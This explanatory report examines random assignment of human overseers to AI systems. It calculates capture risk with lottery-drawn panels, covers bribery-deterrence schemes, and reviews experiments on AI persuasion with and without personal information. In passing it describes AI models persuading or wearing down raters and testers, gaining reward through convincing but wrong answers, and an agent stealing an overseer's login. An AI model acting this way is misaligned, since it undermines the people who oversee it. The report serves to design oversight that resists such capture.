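# Random assignment of human overseers to resist capture and collusion

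## What does it mean to assign overseers at random, and what is it meant to prevent?

Random assignment of overseers means choosing by lot the people who judge someone else's work or conduct. Courts pick jurors this way, and ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, a method that political theorists call sortition. One reason to use a lottery is to make overseers harder to influence. A company or litigant who knows months ahead who will judge a case can study, befriend, frighten or pay that person. If a lottery picks the judge at the last minute, they would have to do the same to everyone who might be picked. Some writers now propose using lotteries to choose the people who rate an artificial intelligence (AI) system's answers during training, test the system before release, and decide whether a company may release it.

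A hypothetical AI lab has two possible rules for releasing a new model. Under the first, one named reviewer, who holds the post for years, reads the safety file and approves or refuses the release. Under the second, the lab keeps a list of 100 qualified people, and on the day of the decision a lottery picks three of them to read the file and decide by majority vote. The lottery can produce 161,700 different trios, and each person on the list has a 3% chance of being picked. Someone who wants a dangerous model approved has only one known reviewer to win over under the first rule, but under the second they don't know whom to approach until the day of the decision.

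An overseer is a person who judges an AI output, a model or a lab's decision, and whose verdict has consequences. The pool is everyone who could become an overseer for a given case, here the 100 people on the list. The draw is the random choice of people from the pool. The people drawn for a case form the panel, which decides by a stated rule such as a majority vote.

Capture means that an overseer comes to serve the interests of whoever they oversee, through money, pressure, career hopes or familiarity. It can happen without any agreement between them. For example, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe "cognitive capture", in which regulators unwittingly adopt an industry's way of thinking after long contact with its insiders. Collusion is a spoken or tacit agreement to give a false report, either between an overseer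 and the overseen or among several overseers.

Idowu and colleagues also list the conditions that keep collusion going: a small group meets repeatedly, its members can watch one another, the stakes are high, everyone in the group gains, newcomers find it hard to get in, and the group can detect and punish a member who stops cooperating. Drawing new overseers for every case makes repeated meetings unlikely, though it doesn't lower the stakes. Three strangers who will probably never serve together again have little to offer one another, because they can't count on a later case in which to return a favour.

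A last quantity, the targeting advantage, is how much more often an attempt to influence an overseer succeeds when the attacker knows who the overseer is than when the overseer is an unknown member of the pool. If a sales pitch worked on a known reviewer 30% of the time and on an unknown one 20% of the time, the advantage would be ten percentage points. When the advantage is close to zero, hiding the overseer's name gives little protection. It is probably large for bribery, since a bribe has to reach a specific person.

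### Who enters the pool, who gets the case, and for how long

An institution can use a lottery to fill its pool of overseers, to match them to cases, or to decide when to replace them, and it can do any one of these without the others. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram, treat each differently. To fill the board, a committee interviews candidates, the board votes, and managers formally appoint the winners, whose names are public. Staff randomly assign each standard case to five members, subject to availability and eligibility, and at least one must come from the region that the post mainly affects. Each assignment lasts for one case, while members serve for three years and can stay for up to nine. The committee that selects the cases works by yearly rotation instead. Someone trying to sway a single ruling therefore cannot be sure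 in advance which members will decide it, but the people who choose which disputes the board hears stay much the same for a year.

Who enters the pool matters because a lottery can only draw from the people in it. If the invented lab fills its pool with friends, all three overseers drawn will be friends. A pool can also be skewed without bad intent. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that volunteers for citizens' assemblies, groups of residents who deliberate on policy, are usually highly self-selected in background and ideology. Refusals skew the group further, since the people who serve are those drawn minus those unwilling to take part (*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, 2025).

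*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that many AI experts hold shares in the leading companies, and recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit. It also warns that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. The alternative is to assign auditors, either by a regulator's choice, which is not random, or by a random draw.

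Rotation, which means replacing an overseer after a set time, need not be random. Suppose a lab replaced its only reviewer every January with the next person on an alphabetical list. This would limit how familiar each reviewer became with the people they review, but anyone with the list could work out who the reviewer will be in three years and bribe them in advance. A lottery for a ten-year post has the opposite weakness, because nobody can predict who will be chosen, but anyone who wants to influence that person then has ten years to do it.

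A random assignment can also become public well before the decision. If the lab drew its three reviewers on Monday, published their names and held the vote on Friday, an attacker would have four days to try to influence them. American federal appeals courts differ widely in how early they name the judges on a panel. The Fourth Circuit kept the names of its three judges secret until 8:30 on the morning of argument, according to the Maryland Appellate Blog's *Reflecting on Secrecy in 4th Circuit Panel Composition* (2013). One reason the post gives is that lawyers might otherwise tailor their pitches to particular judges. The Tenth Circuit has published names two weeks ahead, as 717 Madison Place's *Article suggestion* reports. The District of Columbia Circuit has given about a month's notice, and used to tell the parties even earlier, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Random Assignment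 of Judges at the Court of Appeals*. Lawyers use the time to study the judges' questioning styles and past cases, as Carlton Fields' *Prepping for the Panel (Or Not)* explains. That is legitimate and may improve the argument, but early notice also gives time to anyone who wants to influence the judges improperly.

Random checking differs from random assignment because chance decides whether an answer is checked, not who checks it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models one AI system that answers questions and a second, fixed system that checks an answer with probability p. Training pushes the first system towards good behaviour when p × (a − m) is greater than g, where a is the reward for an answer that passes or goes unchecked, m is the lower reward for one that the checker catches, and g is the extra gain from a bad answer. If a − m is 10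 and g is 2, more than one answer in five must be checked. If the checker were captured and passed everything, the gap between the rewards would vanish and no frequency of checking would help.

### Raters, testers and reviewers

The first human judgments of a model come from raters during training. A rater sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. From many such choices, the lab trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Labs usually model the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a one-point lead predicts that 73% will prefer A, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. (*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min,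 Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same calculation for a public leaderboard, where each model has a score instead of each answer.) The main model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and through it a rater's choices continue to influence answers that no human reads.

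The model can influence raters without planning to. Training reinforces whatever raters approve, and they may approve a wrong answer because it reads well. Agarwal and colleagues model this as the extra gain from a persuasive but incorrect response. A lab could press its raters to work faster or score more generously. An outside party could pay raters, or sign up as one, to slant what the model later tells people about a product or a government. Raters could also copy one another to finish sooner.

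Testers work later, before release, and many are red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) classes red-teaming as oversight but training on human feedback as "control", its term for operational measures taken before or during use. The definition of overseer given above is broader and includes raters. The lab stands out among those with a motive to influence a tester because it wants to release the model and often controls the tester's pay or access. A rival might want a damning report, and a criminal might want a weakness to go unreported. A colleague might press a tester to drop a finding that would delay everyone. The model can also influence testers, who spend hours in conversation with it. An article from MIT Sloan describes "persuasion bombing", in which a chatbot responds to a checker's doubts with escalating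 rhetoric until the person is convinced or worn down.

Reviewers, such as those at the invented lab, judge whether a lab followed its own safety rules and whether a release should go ahead. They may be employees, board members or outside auditors. Managers can offer them promotion or further contracts, and can choose what they read. An investor or a government may want a particular answer. Two reviewers may trade votes. A model that drafts or summarises the safety file would be writing part of the evidence about itself. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) adds a case in which an AI agent steals an overseer's login and acts in that person's name, without having to persuade anyone. Choosing overseers at random does little to prevent this if one breach exposes everyone's login.

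### Before the draw, before the verdict, after the verdict

Before the draw, an attacker can target the whole pool, the list of its members, or the lottery itself. Targeting the whole pool is expensive if it takes 100 bribes, and how much a draw lowers the chance of capture can be calculated. It is easier if one argument persuades most people. In an exchange with Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who study how AI assistance could strengthen human raters, a commenter argued that a committee is a physical system whose verdict a capable AI could predict. The researchers replied that people would still have to check whether such predictions were right. If the commenter is correct, a draw conceals only the differences between members of the pool.

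An adversary who learns which overseers were drawn can still try to corrupt them. Algorand, a digital currency whose records need the approval of randomly selected users, was designed on the assumption that an adversary could corrupt anyone instantly. *Algorand* (2016) explains that such an adversary would corrupt a known committee before it began its discussion, so the draw is secret and only the selected users learn that they have been selected. *Another Look at ALGORAND* (2019) objects that the adversary could pay those users to announce themselves. The invented lab has the same problem, since secrecy protects its three reviewers from being approached, but any of them could still contact someone and offer to take a bribe.

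A shorter gap between draw and verdict leaves less time for such a deal, but also less time to read. Three people who learn at nine in the morning that they must decide by five may approve whatever summary the lab gives them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently, and recommends minimum review budgets and access to the primary evidence. It also recommends that a named person be responsible for a system's safety from end to end, which is hard to reconcile with an anonymous panel. The lab could still have both by naming an executive who answers for the system and drawing the people who check the executive's decision.

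An attacker can promise to reward a reviewer, or threaten to harm them, after the verdict. These promises and threats lose force if nobody can tell how the reviewer voted. The Oversight Board leaves panel members' names out of its published decisions, for their safety. Algorand's users sign with a single-use digital key and then destroy it, so an adversary who corrupts them later cannot make them sign a different verdict. Human reviewers have no comparable constraint and can tell a future employer how the vote went. To limit the influence of career hopes, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods before people move between an auditor and a company it has audited.

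*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* claims that a group sampled afresh for each decision "cannot be targeted for bribery or undue influence", whereas representatives with fixed terms can. This is too strong. Nobody can know which people to bribe before the draw, but members can still be bribed if their names leak afterward, or rewarded a year later.

### How much research there is on drawing AI's overseers by lot

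No published experiment appears to compare randomly drawn human overseers of AI with overseers whom the overseen could identify in advance. The closest work is a security analysis by Ditz and colleagues, several of them at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They treat overseers as targets of attack and distinguish bribery, which corrupts an overseer's intentions, from coercion, which takes away the overseer's control over their own actions. Their countermeasures are intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency, staff training and simulated attacks. They call this list a minimal set, and it includes neither random assignment nor rotation. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits and rotating oversight arrangements, but for AI agents that watch other AI agents.

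Some experimental evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two randomly chosen, unnamed models. The site assigns models to voters at random, rather than overseers to models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) and Min and colleagues both found in simulations that dishonest voters could recognise models from their answers and shift the rankings. Random pairing slowed the simplest attack, because voters seldom saw the model they wanted to promote, but it did not keep the models anonymous.

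Proposals for choosing overseers at random are easier to find than tests of them. Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), argues for "citizen oversight juries" drawn by lot to guard state institutions against capture. Critics of sortition fear that elites would manipulate randomly chosen citizens more easily than officials, a risk Bagg attributes to the open-ended legislative tasks that most schemes would give those citizens. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sketches an assembly of 100 British citizens, chosen by lot, to deliberate on the risks of AI persuasion, but this assembly would consider public policy rather than review a particular lab. The essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* comes closer to the invented lab. It proposes randomly drawn juries for the safety review of highly capable AI and asserts that random selection "shields against capture". Measured results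 on whether random selection does this come from courts, sports judging, scientific peer review and company audits, so applying them to AI is an inference.

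## By how much does a random draw lower the chance of capture?

Suppose an attacker has bribed 10 of the 100 people on the invented lab's list, without knowing which of them will serve. If the lottery picks a single reviewer, the chance of picking a bribed one is 10%. If it picks three, who decide by majority, the attacker needs at least two of them. Of the 161,700 possible trios, 4,050 contain exactly two bribed people (45 possible pairs, each combined with one of 90 unbribed colleagues), and 120 contain three. The attacker therefore has a majority in 4,170 trios, or 2.6%.

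The general form of this sum is the hypergeometric formula, which covers draws in which nobody can come up twice. If a pool of N people has M captured members, the chance that a panel of n contains exactly m of them is

C(M, m) × C(N − M, n − m) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Adding up the results for every m greater than n/2 gives the chance of a captured majority. Bettinger, Barbero and Hasan (2022), in *Collusion-Resistant Worker Set Selection for Transparent and Verifiable Voting*, apply the formula to an electronic referendum in which some voters' devices also help to count the votes. In the original design an organiser chose those voters and could have picked accomplices. A public lottery in place of the organiser makes nobody more honest, but it allows the designers to calculate the risk.

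How much a larger panel helps depends on how much of the pool the attacker already holds:

| Captured members in a pool of 100 | One overseer | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 2.6% | 0.16% |
| 20 | 20% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 40 | 40% | 35% | 28% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 60% | 65% | 72% |

With 10 captured members, going from one overseer to seven cuts the risk about sixtyfold. With 40, it cuts the risk by less than a third, and with 60, it raises the risk. A larger random panel tends to resemble the pool more closely, which helps when most of the pool is honest. If most of the pool is corrupt, the panel can avoid capture only when the draw is unrepresentative, and this is less likely with a larger panel.

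The reduction is larger when the comparison is with a known panel. An attacker who knows the three names in advance can capture a majority with two bribes. Two bribes placed blindly in the pool of 100 capture a majority in only one of 1,650 draws. The attacker has to capture 50 people for an even chance of a majority, and 99 for certainty.

An attacker could save money by promising to pay only those who are on the panel and vote as asked. The attacker then pays only two or three bribes, as before, but has to make the offer to everyone in the pool. Suppose each person who hears it has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is about 10% if the attacker approaches two known reviewers, and more than 99% if the attacker approaches all 100 people. Against this kind of attacker, the draw works mainly by increasing the risk of exposure.

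The chance of capture also depends on the voting rule. If the lab required all three reviewers to approve a release, an attacker who had bribed 10 people would succeed only 0.07% of the time. But that rule also gives each reviewer a veto, so a rival who had bribed the same 10 people to block the release would succeed 27% of the time, whenever at least one of them was on the panel.

Engineers make similar calculations for blockchains, which are digital records that many computers maintain jointly. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) calculates how large a random committee must be so that an attacker who controls a quarter of the network has less than about a one-in-a-million chance of breaking it. The committee needs more than 600 members if corrupting a third of them is enough to break it, but only 80 if it takes half. A lab can hardly convene 80 expert reviewers for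 every release, so it has to rely much more on keeping corrupt reviewers out of the pool.

### Trying again until the draw is favourable

The 2.6% risk applies to a single draw. A lab that receives a refusal might change a few pages of the safety file and submit it again to three new people. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2.6%, that chance is 23% after ten attempts and reaches about 50% after 27. With 40 captured people in the pool, at least one success is more likely than not after two attempts.

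*Blockchain Scalability and Security* (2022) approximates the risk over repeated draws by multiplying the risk of one committee by the number of committees. This works while the product is small, but for 27 attempts at 2.6% each it gives 70% instead of 51%. Blockchain designers can tolerate many draws because their committees are large. In *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021), the network has 4,000 computers, of which 1,333 are malicious. A random committee of 240 has a malicious majority less than three times in 100 million, and even with almost 20 committees, the chance that any of them has one is below one in a million.

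A lab may not need to wait for a refusal. If it learns the reviewers' names before the vote and can withdraw its application without penalty, it can keep reapplying until it draws a panel it likes. That would help the lab even if no reviewer had taken a bribe, since honest reviewers also differ in how strict they are.

The simplest defence is to limit resubmissions. With at most three attempts, the risk in the example is 7.5%. Withdrawals have to count as attempts, or a lab could avoid the limit by withdrawing. A stricter rule keeps the first verdict unless someone other than the lab judges that the model has changed. The lab could also send every resubmission back to the original panel, which removes the gain from redrawing, but by then the attacker may know who the members are. Another rule could require two newly drawn panels to approve anything an earlier panel refused. Both would have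 bribed majorities only 0.07% of the time. All these rules also delay a lab that has fixed a real fault.

### Persuasion doesn't need a name

So far we have assumed that each person in the pool either has or hasn't taken a bribe before the draw. Persuasion is different because an attacker can put an argument in the safety file, where it can reach whoever the lottery picks. Let t be the attacker's chance of success against a known overseer and u the chance against an unknown one. Drawing a single overseer at the last minute removes the targeting advantage, t − u, but the attacker still succeeds with probability u.

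If t is 0.40 and u is 0.30, the attacker still succeeds 30% of the time. A panel of three can lower this further. If the overseers respond independently, the argument persuades exactly two of them with probability 3u²(1 − u) and all three with probability u³, so it persuades a majority with probability 3u² − 2u³, which is 0.22 for u = 0.30. It would persuade a majority of a known panel of three 35% of the time, so the lab gains both from hiding the names and from using three overseers.

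When u is above one half, a larger panel raises the attacker's chance of success. An argument that convinces 60% of people convinces a majority of three 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71% of the time. Hiding the names still helps if tailoring would have made the argument stronger, but the lab would be safer drawing one overseer than three.

It could also draw three reviewers and require them all to agree, which would lower the attacker's chance to 22%. But honest mistakes would then block more safe models. If each reviewer wrongly rejects a safe model 10% of the time, a panel of three will reject it 27% of the time. How much any of this matters depends on the values of t and u for real AI systems, which only experiments can determine.

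### When overseers share a weakness

A fair lottery selects overseers regardless of whether they are captured, but an attacker may still capture many of them together. Suppose 40 of the 100 people on the lab's list work for one consultancy. In three years out of four nobody on the list is captured, and in the fourth an attacker takes over the consultancy and captures all 40. The list still contains ten captured people on average, but the chance that captured people form a majority on a panel of three, averaged over the four years, rises from 2.6% to 8.8%. For a panel of seven it rises from 0.16% to 7.1%, so the larger panel loses almost all its advantage.

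Persuasion has the same problem. Three reviewers who rely on the same AI-written summary of the evidence may all miss the same omission. Suppose an argument convinces each reviewer 30% of the time, but the reviewers all respond identically in half of cases and independently in the other half. The attacker then wins a majority of three reviewers 26% of the time, compared with 22% if they always responded independently. With seven reviewers, the figures are 21% and 13%. Adding more reviewers can't bring the attacker's chance below 15%, because in the half of cases where they respond identically, the argument still convinces them all 30% of the time.

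One remedy is to restrict who can sit on a panel together. As an alternative to a plain lottery, Bettinger and colleagues propose an algorithm that looks for clusters in a map of who knows whom and then picks people who are far apart on it. If all ten bribed people on the lab's list worked for the same firm, and the rules allowed only one person per firm on a panel, a captured majority of three would be impossible. But the lab has to know about the ties that matter, and the rule doesn't stop someone who bribes ten people at ten different firms. The restriction also makes the draw a little more predictable, since anyone who learns one name can rule out that person's colleagues.

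### Keeping the price of a bribe secret

An attacker who finds out who is on the panel still has to strike a deal, and a deal is more likely to fail when one side doesn't know what the other would accept. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, analysed groups whose members collude while each holds private information. Building on that work, Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, ask whether an institution should deliberately create such private information. They propose giving monitors different, randomly chosen incentives and keeping these secret from the people they monitor. An attacker who learned the result of a random draw would then still not know how much the overseer stands to lose.

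The model has a principal (such as an environmental agency), an agent (such as a factory) and a monitor (such as the agency's inspector). Suppose, using illustrative sums, that the factory can save $10,000 by dumping its waste illegally but pays a $20,000 penalty if the inspector reports it. The inspector can instead take a bribe and destroy the evidence. The agency then discovers the false report half the time and dismisses the inspector, who loses the wage. An inspector who cares only about money will therefore accept any bribe worth more than half the wage.

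With a fixed wage that everybody knows, the agency has to pay $20,000. The inspector then wants more than $10,000 to lie, which is more than the factory saves by dumping. At any lower wage, the factory could dump, pay the bribe and keep the difference. If bribery were impossible, the agency could deter dumping without paying any wage at all, because the threat of the penalty would be enough. (The model sets the inspector's alternative earnings at zero, so "wage" is best read as a premium over what the inspector could earn elsewhere.)

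The agency could instead toss a coin for each inspector and secretly pay either nothing or $20,000. A factory that offers a tiny bribe then succeeds with half the inspectors and gains $10,000. With the other half it pays the penalty and ends up $10,000 worse off, so on average it gains nothing. If it offers $10,000, which every inspector would accept, the bribe uses up the whole saving. Dumping is no longer profitable, and the average wage falls from $20,000 to $10,000.

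The agency can save more by using intermediate wages. Under the coin toss, a $5,000 bribe is a clear mistake for the factory because a tiny bribe would win over the same inspectors, so the agency is paying more than it needs to deter the larger bribe. In the cheapest scheme, half the inspectors still get nothing, but the rest get wages spread between zero and $20,000. The share of inspectors with a wage of w or less is 10,000 ÷ (20,000 − w/2). A $5,000 bribe now succeeds with two thirds of the inspectors, and the factory exactly breaks even, as it does with every other bribe up to $10,000. The average wage falls to about $6,100, a saving of 69%.

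Ortner and Chassang compare the two-wage version to Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors who offered a bribe could not tell whether the inspector was an ordinary one or one who was much harder to corrupt.

### When random pay is a mistake

Real inspectors also differ in how much they mind lying, and the factory cannot see this either. Ortner and Chassang represent each inspector's reluctance as a private cost in money. Random wages are still the best use of a given wage budget if the cumulative distribution of these costs is concave between zero and the penalty, meaning that many inspectors have little reluctance and each extra dollar of bribe adds fewer willing inspectors than the last. If the distribution is convex, so that few inspectors would accept small bribes and each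 extra dollar adds more willing inspectors than the last, the agency should pay everyone the same.

To see why, suppose the share of inspectors with a reluctance below x thousand dollars is (x/20)², which is convex. The factory offers $10,000 and everyone earns $8,000. The bribe works on inspectors whose reluctance is below $6,000, the bribe minus half the wage, which is 9% of them. If the agency instead sets each wage by a secret coin toss between nothing and $16,000, the average wage is the same, but the bribe works on 25% of those with no wage and 1% of those with the high one. Random pay therefore raises the bribe's overall success rate from 9% to 13%. If the share is instead the square root of x/20, which is concave, the same switch lowers the success rate from 55% to 51%.

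An agency won't usually know which case it is in, but it might be able to check whether the factory's best bribe under a fixed wage is no more than half the penalty. If so, some random scheme does better. Ortner and Chassang also propose a test that uses only the inspectors' reports. Total reports are a poor guide, because a rise may mean more dumping or more honest reporting. But suppose most inspectors earn a middle wage, a few earn less and a few earn more, and factories can't tell them apart. If the low and high earners, weighted to give the same average wage, report more dumping than inspectors as a whole, then a small move towards more unequal pay will reduce dumping. The test is valid only for small changes, and only if the new pay scheme doesn't itself make inspectors more willing to take bribes, as it might if they thought it unfair.

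The timing of the bribe also matters. In the basic model, the factory dumps first and bribes afterwards. If it can agree the bribe beforehand, it dumps only when the inspector accepts, so it loses nothing if the inspector refuses. In an online appendix, Ortner and Chassang show that random wages still save money in this case, but the cheapest scheme no longer stops all the dumping. If each offence did $40,000 of damage in the example above, the agency would do best to tolerate dumping about 14% of the time, because preventing that dumping would cost more in wages than it saved in damage. An AI lab could easily make such a deal with a long-serving reviewer, but it would have much less opportunity to make one with a panel drawn on the day.

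The scheme also fails if inspectors can prove what they earn. An unproven claim to require a large bribe is less of a problem, because inspectors who would accept a small one have good reason to claim the same. Ortner and Chassang suggest that varying how closely the agency rechecks each inspector's work may be more practical than varying pay. Extra checks don't harm an honest inspector, and a contract is unlikely to reveal them.

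### Making the cheap overseer a bad bargain

In that scheme the factory doesn't know the price of a false report, but it does know what the report is worth. Pollrich and von Negenborn (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, make the value uncertain too. In their example a company wants to build a branch in the better of two locations. The manager knows which one is better but would gain 10 from the wrong choice, and a supervisor who also knows could confirm the truth or take a bribe to lie. The company secretly picks one of three contracts with equal probability and tells only the supervisor which it is. Both face large penalties if their reports disagree, so neither gains by lying alone. Their payoffs before any bribe, with the manager's 10 included, are:

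| Contract | Both tell the truth: manager, supervisor | Both lie: manager, supervisor | Least the supervisor would accept to lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 22, −11 | 32, −11 | 0 |
| B | −22, 11 | 10, 0 | 11 |
| C | 0, 0 | −12, 11 | −11 (would pay up to 11) |

If everyone is honest, the manager and the supervisor each average zero over the three contracts. If the manager offers a bribe of 5, supervisors with contracts A and C accept and the one with contract B refuses. The manager gets 27 under A, −22 under B and −17 under C, an average of −4. All three supervisors accept a bribe just above 11, but lying is worth only 10 on average, so the manager loses again. If the bribe is small and negative, meaning the supervisor pays the manager, only the supervisor with contract C accepts, and lying under that contract costs the manager 12. The used-car market has a similar problem, since the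 sellers most willing to accept a low price are those with "lemons".

Pollrich and von Negenborn prove the much more general result that any decision rule that would work if the supervisor's information were public can also work when the supervisor can be bribed, with an average payment to the supervisor of zero. Ortner and Chassang's scheme only makes deterrence cheaper. The stronger result requires a risk-neutral manager, a company that sticks to the lottery it announced, and fines for the supervisor, who loses 11 under contract A even for telling the truth. If fines are impossible, the company can still bring its costs close to zero by making the contracts with bonuses very rare, but in Pollrich and von Negenborn's construction the manager's possible penalty then has to grow without limit.

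Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026), in *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, see these unlimited penalties as the main obstacle to using the scheme. They calculate that a version with bounded payments would cost at least three quarters of what the bribe is worth to the colluders, and they offer a way to do it for half of the bribe's worth. They also object that Ortner and Chassang's mechanism fails if monitoring is imperfect. Once an inspector has found evidence, the factory always does better by offering at least a small bribe, because some inspectors may accept it.

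Their alternative resembles poker. Suppose a developer stands to make £10 million from a hotel, and an auditor may find evidence that it would harm wildlife. The regulator could promise the auditor £10.1 million for any such evidence. Instead, it gives the auditor and the developer each a secret random number between 0 and 1. If the evidence comes out, a person wins £10.1 million if their number is at least twice the other's. Each wins a quarter of the time, so the average total payout is £5.05 million.

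Suppose the two consider hiding the evidence and splitting the £10 million equally. Someone whose number is close to 1 refuses, because they expect about £5.05 million from refusing and only £5 million from splitting. Anyone still willing to split must therefore have a lower number, which makes refusing attractive to the holder of the next-highest number, and so on until nobody will agree to split. A criminal go-between who learned both numbers could still arrange a split, so the full version replaces the fixed "half" with another secret random number.

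Stapenhurst and Clausen find that adding people who could expose the evidence makes deterrence cheaper. With n participants, the cost falls to 1/n of what is at stake, so a developer and three auditors would cut it to a quarter. This argument for panels does not depend on majority voting, but it assumes that any one member can produce hard evidence that the others cannot suppress. The scheme also requires the regulator to pay large prizes to the developer whose project it has refused, which would be hard to defend in public.

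These results are theoretical and cover only deals between overseers and those they oversee. A reviewer whom an AI system has convinced will approve the wrong model without a bribe, whatever the reviewer is paid. The schemes also require that those being overseen not know the overseers' incentives. An AI lab that pays its own reviewers can look up their incentives, so someone else would have to set and pay the rewards.

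## Does an AI gain much by knowing whom it must persuade?

The 40% and 30% chances of persuading a known and an unknown overseer in the example above were invented. Experiments on AI persuasion allow a rough estimate of the real gap, because in some of them researchers compared an AI that had facts about the person it was talking to with one that had none. The people in these experiments were paid participants, not overseers, and most of them talked about politics.

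### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the person they faced: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Before and after the debate, participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale.

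Participants had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after debating GPT-4 with the six facts than after debating a human without them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cites this figure as the effect of personalisation. The figure combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and of giving GPT-4 personal information. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% compared with a human, although this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

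The targeting advantage can be estimated by comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The odds were 49% higher with the facts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. Salvi and colleagues originally called this difference statistically significant, but withdrew the claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. If an AI persuades an unknown overseer 30% of the time, a 49% increase in the odds would give it a 39% chance with a known one, which is very close to the invented figure, but the interval for that chance runs from 29% to 49%. The experiment is therefore compatible with no targeting advantage and with one of nearly 20 percentage points.

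Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The study tested three ways of using personal information. The simplest was to show the model the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The second was to train models on earlier conversations that included these details and nine demographic and political facts. The third used the same information in a reward model, which picked the most persuasive of several replies.

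Giving the model personal information about the person it was persuading added an average of 0.43 points to the change in opinion (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using that information added more than one point in any of the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a conversation without it moved opinions by 8.5 points, so about 95% of the effect did not depend on it. Other changes made more difference. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions 2.3 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of their training differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved opinions. Using ten times as much computing power in the initial training added about 1.6 points.

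If the chance of persuading an overseer rose in the same proportion, an AI with a 30% chance against an unknown overseer would have about a 31.5% chance against a known one. Its chance of persuading a majority of three overseers would be 23.5% if it knew who they were and 21.6% if it did not.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 groups, and their wide interval includes effects as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. They also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. That left little room for evidence, and choosing the right appeal may matter more when there is space for only one. Their participants had to argue an assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal facts they tended to become more attached to it. Overseers don't usually have to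 defend a side before they judge. The larger study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, is the better guide for a long review.

Other research is similarly split. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages matched to people's personalities or values can outperform generic ones, but that large studies have found little gain over a strong generic prompt.

### Tailoring the message to the wrong person

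An attacker who expects one overseer and gets another may have prepared the wrong argument. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested something similar in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*. Americans read six short charity appeals, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone with the opposite traits.

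In the first study, correctly tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored appeals raised less. In the second, readers gave 13.7% of the bonus to correctly tailored appeals, 11.1% to generic ones and 11.0% to wrongly tailored ones. On a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, they rated the AI's correctly tailored appeals 4.93, its generic ones 4.94 and its wrongly tailored ones 4.55.

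An AI that doesn't know who the overseer will be should therefore write for everyone instead of guessing. It may lose some persuasiveness that way, since accurate tailoring increased donations in the second study, though it didn't improve ratings. Caffier and colleagues also used complete opposites, whereas an overseer drawn from a pool of similar professionals would usually share some traits with the person the AI had in mind.

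| Experiment | People | Result without personal information | Added by personal information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Odds of agreement 22% higher than with a human opponent (not significant) | Odds a further 49% higher (interval: 3% lower to 128% higher) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | Opinions moved 8.5 points out of 100 | 0.43 points (interval: 0.22 to 0.64) |
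| Caffier and colleagues | 658 and 642 | Generic appeals received 11.1% of the bonus (second study) | No significant gain in the first study, 2.6 percentage points in the second |

### Why a generic argument works so well

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests why personalisation adds so little, although it did not test personalisation directly. The study compared AI models with human persuaders, including elite debaters, four of them world champions, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions by about 14 points and the debaters by 8.3. A debater typically took a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced almost 300 words immediately.

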